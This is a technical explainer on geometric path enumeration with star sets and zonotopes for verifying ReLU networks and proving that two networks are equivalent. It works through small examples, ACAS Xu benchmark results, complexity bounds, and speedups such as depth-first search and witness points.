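# Geometric path enumeration for verifying ReLU networks and for comparing two networks

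## Background: ReLU networks, sets and equivalence

Geometric path enumeration is a method for proving facts about neural networks. It runs a network on a whole region of inputs at once, represented as a geometric set, and splits the set wherever the network's computation differs between parts of it. The pieces from the last layer together contain every output the region can produce. Ordinary testing runs the network on one input at a time and gives no guarantee about the inputs in between. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues developed the method for a single network in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) extended it to two networks in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, so that it can prove that a compressed network behaves like the original.

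### Networks and the verification question

A feed-forward network sends a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Layer i multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights Wᵢ, adds a vector of biases bᵢ, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  yᵢ = ReLU(z⁽ⁱ⁾).

Here y₀ is the input and yₖ is the output of a network with k layers. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of z⁽ⁱ⁾ belongs to one neuron, which is on when the entry is positive and off when it is negative. Many networks omit the ReLU from the last layer so that their outputs can be negative.

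*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) defines the verification problem as checking whether a network maps any input in a set I to an output in an unsafe set U, where both sets are described by linear inequalities. If such an input exists, a good tool also returns it as a counterexample.

A network small enough to check by hand comes from Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

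z₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ + 1,  z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1,

y₁ = 2·ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2,  y₂ = −ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂) + 2.

Suppose that outputs with y₁ ≥ 2.5 are unsafe. The input (0, 0) gives z₁ = z₂ = 1 and y₁ = 3, so a single run shows that the network is unsafe. If only outputs with y₁ ≥ 4 are unsafe, no finite number of runs can prove the network safe, because all of the infinitely many inputs in the square must give y₁ < 4.

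### Paths

The ReLUs make the problem hard. Without them, a network would be one affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), and solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, would quickly answer the question. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete with ReLUs. They also gave the commercial solver Gurobi eight simple queries about two small aircraft networks. It answered three in about a second each and did not finish the other five within four hours. The logs showed that the five timeouts were the queries where Gurobi had to try neurons in both states.

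Fixing the state of every ReLU neuron as on or off makes the whole network an affine function. A neuron that is on copies its input and one that is off outputs zero. Both operations are linear, so the network is a composition of affine functions, which is itself affine. A path is a choice of on or off for every ReLU neuron in the network.

In the small network above, z₂ lies between 1 and 4 on the whole square, so its neuron is always on. The value z₁ ranges from −1 to 2, so its neuron is unstable, meaning that its input can be both negative and positive over the set of inputs considered. So only two of the four conceivable paths occur. Where z₁ is positive, the outputs are y₁ = 3 − 5x₁ and y₂ = −1 − 5x₂. Where z₁ is negative, they are y₁ = 1 − x₁ − 2x₂ and y₂ = −2x₁ − 4x₂. The two pairs of formulas agree along the line z₁ = 0. On the square, 3 − 5x₁ is at most 3 and 1 − x₁ − 2x₂ is at most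 1, so one small calculation per path is enough to prove that y₁ never reaches 4.

A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ paths. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to enumerate, but Tran et al. and Bak et al. both report that the actual number is usually far smaller. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) gives an upper bound on the expected number of regions in which a network is linear. In its experiments, the count stayed well below the exponential maximum both at initialisation and throughout training. These results don't guarantee a small count for a particular network and input set, and the number of paths is still the main factor in whether exact enumeration finishes.

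### Zonotopes and star sets

To follow paths with sets instead of points, a program must store each set in a form that lets it efficiently apply an affine layer to the set, find the range of a single neuron's input, and cut the set along the plane where that input is zero. Bak and colleagues point out that nobody knows an efficient way to apply a general affine map in high dimensions to a set stored as a list of linear inequalities, the obvious format. Geometric path enumeration instead stores a simple set in a few variables, together with the affine map that turns it into the set of interest.

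The simplest case is the zonotope, the image of a box under an affine map:

Z = { c + Gα : α ∈ [−1, 1]ᵖ }.

The vector c is the centre, and the columns of the matrix G are the generators. Changing the variable αⱼ moves the point back and forth along the j-th generator. The unit square is a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

The image of the zonotope under an affine map x ↦ Wx + b is exactly the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. In the small network, the hidden layer's affine map turns the square into a parallelogram with centre (0.5, 2.5) and generators (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the tool VeryDiff, stresses that the variables α keep their meaning throughout. A given α identifies both an input in the square and the value that input produces in the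 hidden layer. This link makes it possible to compare the outputs of two networks point by point when they receive the same input.

Finding the range of a neuron's input takes one line. Coordinate i of the zonotope lies between

cᵢ − Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| and cᵢ + Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|,

and it reaches both ends, because each αⱼ is free to take the value 1 or −1 regardless of the others. For z₁ the formula gives 0.5 ± (1 + 0.5), the interval from −1 to 2, and for z₂ it gives 2.5 ± 1.5, the interval from 1 to 4. A related test in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) tells whether a plane meets a zonotope. For the plane on which neuron i has input zero, it reduces to checking whether |cᵢ| ≤ Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|. That holds for z₁ (0.5 against 1.5) and fails for z₂ (2.5 against 1.5).

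The intersection of a zonotope with a half-space is not a zonotope in general, as *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems* (2026) notes. For example, the part of the unit square on which z₁ ≤ 0 is the triangle with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, since whenever it contains c + Gα, it also contains c − Gα. No triangle has that symmetry, so this one is not a zonotope. The trapezium on the other side of the cut is not a zonotope either. Some cuts do produce zonotopes, such as slicing the square along x₁ = 0.5, which leaves two rectangles, but the planes along which neurons switch on and off rarely give such cuts.

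Star sets remove the restriction. A star set has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but α ranges over an arbitrary polytope P, which the literature calls the predicate:

S = { c + Gα : α ∈ P }.

A zonotope is thus a star set whose predicate contains nothing but a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Any bounded polytope is a star set too: take zero as the centre, the identity matrix as G and the polytope itself as P. An affine map changes c and G exactly as before and leaves P alone. To cut the set with a half-space d·x ≤ e, one substitutes c + Gα for x and obtains

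(dG)α ≤ e − d·c,

which is a linear constraint on α. Adding it to P completes the cut, with c and G unchanged. In the example, the condition z₁ ≤ 0 becomes −α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≤ −0.5. A star set therefore stays a star set however many times a program cuts it, at the cost of one more inequality each time.

The extra inequalities make it harder to find the range of a neuron. On the triangle, z₂ equals 2.5 + 0.5α₁ + α₂. The zonotope formula would set α₁ = α₂ = −1 and give a minimum of 1, but that point violates the new constraint. The true minimum is 1.5, at α₁ = 0 and α₂ = −1. Because the variables are no longer independent, the verifier has to solve a linear program to find the best combination that satisfies the predicate. To maximise v·x over a star set, it maximises (vG)α over P and adds v·c. Each linear program is easy to solve, but a verifier may need bounds for many neurons on many pieces. Teuber,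 Kleine Büning and colleagues note that optimising over star sets takes much more computation than applying the closed formula for zonotopes. Much of the later work on the method consists of ways to solve fewer linear programs.

Constrained zonotopes, whose variables must satisfy linear equations, are an alternative to star sets. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* represents a zonotope cut by a half-space exactly, by adding one generator and one linear equation. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) describes how such equations allow the set to be asymmetric, unlike an ordinary zonotope. Like star sets, constrained zonotopes can represent any bounded polytope but lose the closed formula for bounds.

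### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier that follows every path with exact sets is both sound and complete, as Tran and colleagues showed for star sets, but it may take too long to be practical.

The usual way to save time is to compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable value and possibly some unreachable ones. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, the network is safe. If they do overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only values that the network never produces. For example, if we ignore how the neurons in the small network above depend on each other and use only the bounds 0 ≤ ReLU(z₁) ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ ReLU(z₂) ≤ 4, we can conclude only that y₁ lies between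 −2 and 5. This proves that y₁ never reaches 6 but not that it never reaches 4, although its true maximum is 3. Tran and colleagues warn that such errors build up quickly from layer to layer. A tool can recover completeness by refinement, which replaces a loose over-approximation with smaller, more exact pieces until the answer is clear.

People who build verifiers treat unsoundness as by far the worse fault. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the field's annual competition, a correct answer earned 10 points, no answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150. Real software also falls a little short of the mathematical definition, because computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues added safeguards against rounding errors to Reluplex but said these did not guarantee soundness. The organisers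 of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another.

### When two networks count as equivalent

Engineers often replace a trained network with a modified one. They may prune it, deleting connections that seem to matter little, or quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits. They may also retrain it on new data or to resist attacks, or use it as the teacher of a smaller student network (distillation). Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues observe that most compression methods offer empirical evidence, but no proof, that the new network behaves like the old one. Such proofs are attractive in practice because "behave like the old one" is easy to state precisely, whereas writing down what a network ought to do is hard, and for an image classifier perhaps hopeless. However, a network that is equivalent to a faulty original has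 the same faults.

Let R be the reference network (the original), T the test network (the modified one), and X the set of relevant inputs. Two definitions of equivalence are common.

R and T are ε-equivalent if ‖R(x) − T(x)‖ < ε for every x in X. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a vector. A common choice is the Chebyshev norm, the largest absolute value among the vector's entries, so ε limits the difference in each output separately. The definition suits regression, where the output values themselves are the result.

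R and T are top-1 equivalent if, for every x in X, they give the highest score to the same class. This suits classification, where only the highest-scoring class matters. Definitions treat ties differently. Eleftheriadis and colleagues choose the tied class with the lower index, while Teuber, Kern and colleagues require every class that shares the highest score in R to share the highest score in T.

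Two networks can be ε-equivalent for an arbitrarily small positive ε and still classify some inputs differently, because a small change can reverse the order of two nearly tied scores. For example, if R outputs (0.51, 0.49) and T outputs (0.49, 0.51) on the same input, each score differs by only 0.02. This input is consistent with ε-equivalence for ε = 0.03, yet R chooses the first class and T the second. Conversely, two networks can choose the same class even when their scores are far apart. Outputs of (10, 0) and (1, 0) both select the first class, but their first scores differ by 9.

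ε-equivalence in the Chebyshev norm does preserve clear decisions. If R and T are ε-equivalent in this norm, and R's winning class k leads every other class j by at least 2ε on some input, then T's score for k is above R's score for k minus ε, and T's score for j is below R's score for j plus ε. The lead of k in T is therefore greater than 2ε − 2ε = 0, so k still wins. The two networks can disagree only on inputs where R's winning class leads some other class by less than 2ε.

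The two notions also behave differently when someone modifies a network repeatedly. Top-1 equivalence is transitive, so if R agrees with T and T agrees with a third network, then R agrees with the third. Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out that approximate equivalence need not be transitive. With ε = 1, outputs of 0 and 0.8 are close enough, as are 0.8 and 1.6, but 0 and 1.6 are not. A team that compresses a network in several rounds therefore has to compare each version with the original or add up the tolerances. In the worst case, deciding either kind of equivalence is about as hard as verifying a single network.

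### The ACAS Xu networks

Most of the experiments on geometric path enumeration use one family of networks, which were made to compress a large table from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers computed a score for each possible manoeuvre in each of millions of situations and stored the scores in this table. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version still held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 GB, which was too much for certified aircraft computers. They judged that anything under 120 MB would fit.

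Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the table. The network needed only 2.4 MB, but it was fifty times slower to consult than the table and recommended a different manoeuvre in about 2% of the tabulated situations. Pruning 60% of the connections doubled the rate of disagreement, and the gain in speed would have been too small anyway. Splitting the job among 45 small networks worked better, and the array ran slightly faster than the table. Two of the seven quantities that describe an encounter determine which network to use: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory.

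In the benchmark version, each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, for a total of 300 ReLUs. The 45 networks together occupy about 3 MB. The inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so top-1 equivalence here means that both networks give the lowest score to the same advisory.

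Julian and colleagues simulated ten million encounters and found that the networks matched or beat the table on nearly every measure, except how often the system reversed the direction of its advice. But simulation cannot cover every possible encounter, so it could not settle whether the compressed system was safe. For that reason, Katz and colleagues chose the networks as their test case. They formulated ten properties, for example that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved most of them, but it was slow. The first property took about four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the tool ran out of time on the remaining four. Reluplex also found an input on which one network contradicted the original table, confirming a discrepancy that had turned up in simulation.

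The benchmark has stayed in use longer than the tool. The 2025 competition included it, testing properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Each tool had 116 seconds per instance. The ACAS Xu networks are small, with about 13,000 parameters each, compared with 138 million for the competition's largest network, an image classifier. The size of the aircraft system's lookup tables also remains a problem. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) again starts from tables of several gigabytes and proposes a different way to compress them.

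### A pair of networks to compare

Even one ACAS Xu network is far too large to follow by hand. A much smaller pair will serve to compare the methods on the same numbers. Both networks take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and both have two hidden neurons and one output:

R(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

T(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.8·x₂).

The networks differ in a single weight, which is −1 in R and −0.8 in T. Retraining or coarse rounding might cause such a change. Each network has only one output, so there are no classes to rank, and the relevant property is ε-equivalence, which depends on how far apart R(x) and T(x) can be for inputs x in the square.

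## Exact path enumeration with star sets

Tran and colleagues presented their star-set algorithm at a formal methods conference in Porto in October 2019. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) had already proved that a ReLU layer turns a union of polyhedra into another, so a program can compute the exact output set layer by layer. An earlier program from Tran's group did this with ordinary polyhedra. The star-set version avoids the heavy computation needed to apply affine maps to them.

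### The algorithm

Bak and colleagues later restated the algorithm in its simplest form. The program keeps a list of unfinished pieces, each consisting of a star set and a record of the layer and neuron it has reached.

1. Convert the input set to a star set in which the vector α is the input itself, and put this piece on the list.
2. Take a piece from the list. If it is about to enter a new layer, apply the layer's affine map to its centre c and generator matrix G.
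3. Find the possible signs of the next neuron's input zᵢ by minimising and maximising it over the piece, which takes at most two linear programs.
4. If zᵢ is never negative, leave the piece alone. If it is never positive, set entry i of c and row i of G to zero. If it can have either sign, split the piece: add zᵢ ≥ 0 to the predicate of one copy and zᵢ ≤ 0 to the predicate of the other, and set coordinate i to zero in the copy with zᵢ ≤ 0.
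5. Return the results to the list and continue until every piece has passed the last layer.
6. For each finished piece, add the inequalities of the unsafe set to the predicate and ask a linear-programming solver whether any α satisfies them all. If no piece has such an α, the network is safe.

The 2019 version processes the pieces in parallel and finishes each layer for all of them before starting the next. It computes the ranges of a layer's neurons once, when a piece enters the layer, and reuses them for all the smaller pieces that splits in that layer create. If a smaller piece lies entirely on one side of a later neuron's plane, splitting it produces an empty star set, which wastes some time but does not affect the answer.

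*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) adapts the same scheme from ReLUs to other activation functions made up of straight segments.

### Why the answer is exact

At every stage, each input in the original set belongs to at least one piece, and that piece's formula c + Gα gives exactly the values the network computes from that input. This holds at the start, when α is the input. The affine step preserves this property because it performs the same calculation as the network. The ReLU step does too, because it leaves positive coordinates unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, as the network does. A split loses no inputs, because every α satisfies zᵢ ≥ 0 or zᵢ ≤ 0. Inputs on the dividing plane end up in both copies, but zᵢ is zero there, so both copies assign them the same value.

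The finished pieces together therefore make up the exact output range. The method is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe network safe, because any unsafe output the network can produce lies in at least one piece. It is also complete, because it raises no false alarms and always stops. There are no false alarms because any overlap between a piece and the unsafe set consists of outputs the network can produce. The program always stops because each step moves a piece forward by one neuron and creates at most one extra piece.

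Any α the solver finds in the overlap is a counterexample, an input that causes an unsafe output, so there is no need to run the network backwards. The enlarged predicate in step 6 describes every unsafe input on that path. Collecting these predicates over all paths gives the complete set of counterexamples, which Tran and colleagues believed no other approach could construct at the time. They suggest retraining the network on adversarial inputs from this set. A single counterexample is much easier to find, and they note that random simulation is often enough.

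### The running example

The reference network R(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) comes from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026). The task is to prove that R(x) stays below 2.2 on the unit square.

Conversion gives a star set with centre (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the predicate 0 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The affine map of the hidden layer leaves the centre at zero and changes the generators to (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that

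z₁ = α₁ + α₂,  z₂ = α₁ − α₂.

The value z₁ ranges from 0 to 2 over the square. It is never negative, so the program leaves the first neuron's coordinate unchanged. The value z₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the second neuron is unstable and the program splits the square along the diagonal α₁ = α₂.

In the copy with z₂ ≥ 0, the predicate gains the inequality α₂ ≤ α₁, and the generators stay as they are. The output layer adds the two coordinates, which gives (α₁ + α₂) + (α₁ − α₂) = 2α₁. In the copy with z₂ ≤ 0, the predicate gains α₁ ≤ α₂ and the second row of the generator matrix becomes zero. The output is then α₁ + α₂. Since α is the input, these are formulas in x₁ and x₂:

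| Second neuron | Part of the square | Output of R | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | x₂ ≤ x₁ | 2x₁ | 0 to 2 |
| off | x₂ ≥ x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |

The exact output range of R is therefore 0 to 2. To complete the proof, the program adds the unsafe condition to each predicate. On the first path, 2α₁ ≥ 2.2 requires α₁ ≥ 1.1, which contradicts α₁ ≤ 1. On the other path, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 2.2 is impossible because neither variable exceeds 1. Both linear programs are infeasible, so the output never reaches 2.2. Athavale and colleagues also bound this network with a single zonotope and get a range of 0 to 3, which is too loose to prove the property.

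Suppose instead that outputs of 1.9 or more are unsafe. Now both linear programs have solutions, and the predicates describe all the unsafe inputs: those with x₁ ≥ 0.95 and x₂ ≤ x₁, and those with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.9 and x₂ ≥ x₁. These inputs form a strip along the right-hand edge of the square and a small triangle at the square's top-right corner, about 5% of its area. For example, the input (1, 0) is unsafe because its output is 2.

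### How many paths there are

Tran and colleagues show that the procedure solves 2ᴺ feasibility problems in the worst case. Each problem has at most N + p + s inequalities, of which p describe the input set and s describe the safety property. The number of variables does not grow, because a split adds an inequality but no variable. For an ACAS Xu network, every linear program has five variables, one per input. The problems stay small, and the running time depends mainly on how many there are.

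The number of inputs strongly limits the number of paths. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a plane in the input space (a line if there are two inputs). Two inputs follow the same path through this layer if they lie on the same side of every plane, so the number of paths through the layer is the number of regions into which the planes cut the space. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use a classical bound: N planes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

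C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N planes.

The bound comes from adding the planes one at a time. The existing planes cut each new plane into pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. In two dimensions, for example, three lines cut a fourth line into at most four segments, so the fourth line adds at most four regions. Because the new plane has one dimension fewer than the space, the number of regions grows only like the d-th power of N when d is fixed.

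For the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, which has 50 neurons and 5 inputs, the sum gives a bound of 2,369,936 on/off patterns. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, conceivable patterns, so at least 99.9999% of them never occur. With 50 or more inputs, the bound equals 2⁵⁰ and excludes no patterns.

Deeper layers cut these regions further. Inside each region of the first layer, the input of each second-layer neuron is an affine function of x, so it also changes sign along a plane, generally in a different position in each region. If every region at every layer split into the maximum number of parts, the six layers of an ACAS Xu network would produce about 2 × 10³⁸ paths, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to enumerate.

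Real networks stay well below such limits, partly because many planes miss a given region. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Its lines cut the input square into 91 regions, compared with a bound of 211 and about a million possible on/off patterns. A second network, with layers of 10 and 5 neurons, had 20 regions after its first layer and only 41 after its second. A smaller input set reduces the count further. A small box in the first network's input square met only 8 of the 91 regions.

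There is no efficient general way to compute the number of linear regions in advance. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting a network's linear regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. (#P problems involve counting the solutions to an NP problem.) With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether there is more than one region.

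The number of regions also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues compare six definitions in use. The finest treats every on/off pattern that occurs as a separate region, while the coarsest merges all inputs on which the network computes the same affine function. For one small network, the finest gives 7 regions and the coarsest gives 3. Path enumeration splits the inputs by on/off pattern, so it may process several pieces on which the network computes the same function. It can skip patterns that occur only on a boundary. In R, for instance, both neurons have input zero at the corner (0, 0). The finest definition counts this corner as a third region, but the algorithm needs only two pieces.

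### Hardness and the number of inputs

Katz and colleagues proved in two steps that verification is NP-complete. First, they showed that a path is enough to confirm that a counterexample exists, because one linear program can check whether any input follows that path to an unsafe output. Second, they translated 3-SAT into a verification problem. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold. ReLUs can represent each condition as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of its statements that hold. This expression is 0 when s = 0 and 1 when s is 1, 2 or 3.

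Ferlez and Shoukry point out that this translation uses a separate network input for each variable of the formula, so it shows only that verification is hard when there are many inputs. They proved that an algorithm can verify networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs in time polynomial in the number of neurons. Their algorithm lists the regions and solves linear programs on each.

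The exponent in that polynomial grows with the number of inputs, and Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this growth is essentially unavoidable. Let d be the number of inputs, n the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer, and ℓ the number of layers including the output layer. Enumerating regions solves the verification problem in time n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the problem's description. For any fixed depth with at least one hidden layer, no algorithm can solve all instances with an exponent that grows more slowly than linearly in d. This result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT with v variables takes time exponential in v. It holds even for deciding whether a network with a single output ever produces a positive number.

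The proof encodes a hard search problem in a network with very few inputs. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. Froese and colleagues build a network with k inputs and one hidden layer. They give each node a whole number as its code, chosen so that different pairs of nodes have different sums. One set of ReLUs produces a spike of height 1 wherever an input equals the code of a node of the matching colour. Another set produces a spike of height 1 wherever the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the codes of two connected nodes. If the k nodes exist, setting the inputs to their codes produces one spike for each node and one for each pair, so the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise the output stays at least 1 lower. For k = 3, the maximum is 6 if the graph contains such a triangle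 and at most 5 if it does not. A larger graph adds neurons but no inputs, so a fast verifier for networks with few inputs would also find such groups of nodes quickly.

These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given size. A verifier can still settle an easy property of a particular network without listing its regions, for example when a rough approximation shows that the outputs are far from the unsafe set. Froese and colleagues also show that, with unlimited depth, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with only one input.

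### Walking from region to region

Another family of exact methods works in the input space and moves from one linear region to its neighbours. Xu and colleagues start from a single input and record its path as a string of bits, one per neuron. In a network with one hidden layer, flipping one bit reverses one of the inequalities that define the region, and a linear program checks whether any input satisfies the new set. If so, the method has found a neighbouring region and adds it to a queue. Xu and colleagues prove that once the queue is empty, the method has visited every region that overlaps the chosen convex input set. With several hidden layers, the method enumerates the regions of the first layer and repeats the search inside each of them for the next layer, because flipping a bit in an early layer changes the planes of all later layers.

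In the running example, the walk could start at (1, 0), where both neurons are on. Flipping the second bit leads across the diagonal to the other triangle. Flipping the first bit leads only to the corner (0, 0). The walk therefore finds the same two pieces, and the same linear programs give the range from 0 to 2.

Xu and colleagues criticise methods that push the whole input set through the network because the analysis can start only after the computationally intensive forward pass is complete. Their search produces results from its first region and can stop at any time. This helps when the aim is to find the smallest change to an input that alters the network's decision, because each solution limits how far the search still has to go. The criticism applies to the 2019 star-set program, which works layer by layer, but a program that follows one piece to the last layer before returning to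 the others also gets early results. But the search by Xu and colleagues has to store every pattern it has checked, and each region requires a separate test for every neuron whose plane might border it.

A walk also shows how the regions fit together. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) uses a similar search to build a graph of which regions share a face. This information is of interest beyond verification, which only requires each region to be safe.

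### The 2019 experiments

Tran and colleagues implemented their algorithm in a MATLAB tool called NNV and tested it on 17 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a safety property. It proved all 17 safe, taking from about 6 seconds to 25 minutes each. On average, it was 19 times as fast as Katz and colleagues' Reluplex and more than 70 times as fast as the older program based on ordinary polyhedra, which failed to finish 7 of the 17 within an hour.

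The comparison with Reluplex depends heavily on hardware, because NNV ran on 90 processor cores while Reluplex did not use parallel computing. In one test where Tran and colleagues varied the number of cores, NNV took 790 seconds on a single core, somewhat longer than Reluplex's 653, but only 80 seconds on 10 cores and 31 on 90. The algorithm parallelises well because the pieces are independent. The comparison with ordinary polyhedra is better evidence for star sets, since both programs used the same 90 cores.

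About 95% of NNV's time went into computing the output set and the rest into comparing it with the unsafe set, so a user can check further properties on the same inputs in little extra time. In the case above, the output set consisted of 421 star sets. When Tran and colleagues tested it against a different property, which the network violates, 60 of the 421 overlapped the unsafe set. Constructing the complete set of counterexamples from those 60 took one second.

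Image classifiers were much harder to verify. Tran and colleagues trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels and looked for the largest change to every pixel that provably leaves one image's label unchanged. For the smallest network, with 140 neurons, the exact method proved that the label stays the same for changes of up to 0.0058 per pixel, then ran out of memory because there were too many star sets. For the other four, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it reached the one-hour limit without a result. With 784 inputs, the bound on the number of regions is too large to keep exact enumeration manageable. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, still describes the tool's exact mode as often infeasible for high-dimensional inputs or very large networks.

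On the ACAS Xu networks, other exact methods soon improved on the original times. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that a method that stores how each polytope's faces fit together outperformed both Reluplex and the exact star-set program. Bak and colleagues kept the star sets and reduced the work of processing them along each path. They could not reduce the number of paths, because their program, like NNV, enumerates every path that the input set can follow. For one property of one ACAS Xu network, both programs explored 338,600 paths.

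## Faster exact enumeration on the ACAS Xu networks

Bak and colleagues' faster program became the exact mode of the nnenum tool. They added one change at a time to the basic star-set algorithm and timed each version on the same 180 instances, properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each instance had a ten-minute limit on a six-core laptop, so testing one version could take up to 30 hours.

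Most of the changes speed up the step that checks whether a neuron's input can be positive, negative or both on the current piece. The program repeats this step for many neurons on every path, and at first it solved two linear programs each time.

### Search order

The algorithm keeps a list of unfinished pieces and can process them in any order. A breadth-first search takes the piece that has advanced least, so all the pieces move through the network together. The 2019 program did roughly this. A depth-first search takes the piece that has advanced furthest and follows it to the last layer before returning to the others. Both searches cover the same pieces, so they give the same answer.

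Breadth-first search solved 90 of the 180 instances within the limit, and depth-first search solved about 120. The additional instances were all violations of property 2. The program can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but it can only find one in a piece that has passed the last layer. Depth-first search produces such a piece almost at once, whereas breadth-first search must first take all the pieces through the earlier layers. When a property holds, the program must follow every path with either search, and the two took similar times.

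Depth-first search also needs much less memory than breadth-first search, which may have to store hundreds of thousands of pieces. At each split, the program stores one piece and follows the other. A path through an ACAS Xu network has at most 300 splits, so the program stores no more than about 300 pieces at any time.

### Finding a neuron's sign

To find the possible signs of a neuron's input z, the baseline program made two copies of the star set, added z ≤ 0 to one and z ≥ 0 to the other, and called the linear-programming solver to check whether each copy contained any points. A simpler method computes the minimum and maximum of z over the original set. This gives the same answer, because some point has z ≤ 0 exactly when the minimum is at most zero, and some point has z ≥ 0 exactly when the maximum is at least zero. The program needs only the signs, but computing the exact bounds avoids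 the copying.

Tran and colleagues had already used bounds in their program but had not measured the benefit. On property 1 for network 1-1, bounds cut the time from more than ten minutes to 399 seconds. Bak (2020) explained in a talk about the work, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, that the program had spent most of its time making unnecessary copies. Once those were removed, it spent most of its time solving linear programs.

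A known point in the piece can make one of the two linear programs unnecessary. The algorithm picks any input from the set and updates its values layer by layer along with the star set. If this witness gives z a positive value, the maximum must be positive too, so the algorithm only has to compute the minimum. The neuron is always on if the minimum is zero or more, and unstable if it is negative. If the witness gives a negative value, the algorithm computes only the maximum. It needs both linear programs only when the witness gives exactly zero.

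For the network R(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, the corner (1, 0) can serve as the witness, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1. The minimum of z₁ is 0, so the first neuron is always on. The minimum of z₂ is −1, at the corner (0, 1), so the second neuron is unstable. Finding this out takes two linear programs instead of four. After the split, (1, 0) remains the witness for the piece with z₂ ≥ 0, and (0, 1), where the solver found the minimum, becomes the witness for the other piece. The centre of the square would be a worse witness because z₂ is zero there. On property 1 for network 1-1, the witness reduced the time from 399 seconds to 166.

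The program can often avoid solving linear programs. It keeps a zonotope alongside each star set, which starts as the input box and goes through the same affine maps. Setting a coordinate to zero is also an affine map, so the program can apply that step to the zonotope exactly. The program does not apply the cuts to the zonotope, because a zonotope cut by a half-space is generally no longer a zonotope.

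Cuts only remove points, so a zonotope that ignores them still contains the whole star set. If the closed formula shows that z has the same sign everywhere on the zonotope, z also has that sign everywhere on the star set, and the program moves on without calling the solver. If z takes both signs on the zonotope, the program uses the witness and a linear program instead. A loose zonotope can therefore slow the program slightly but cannot make its answer wrong.

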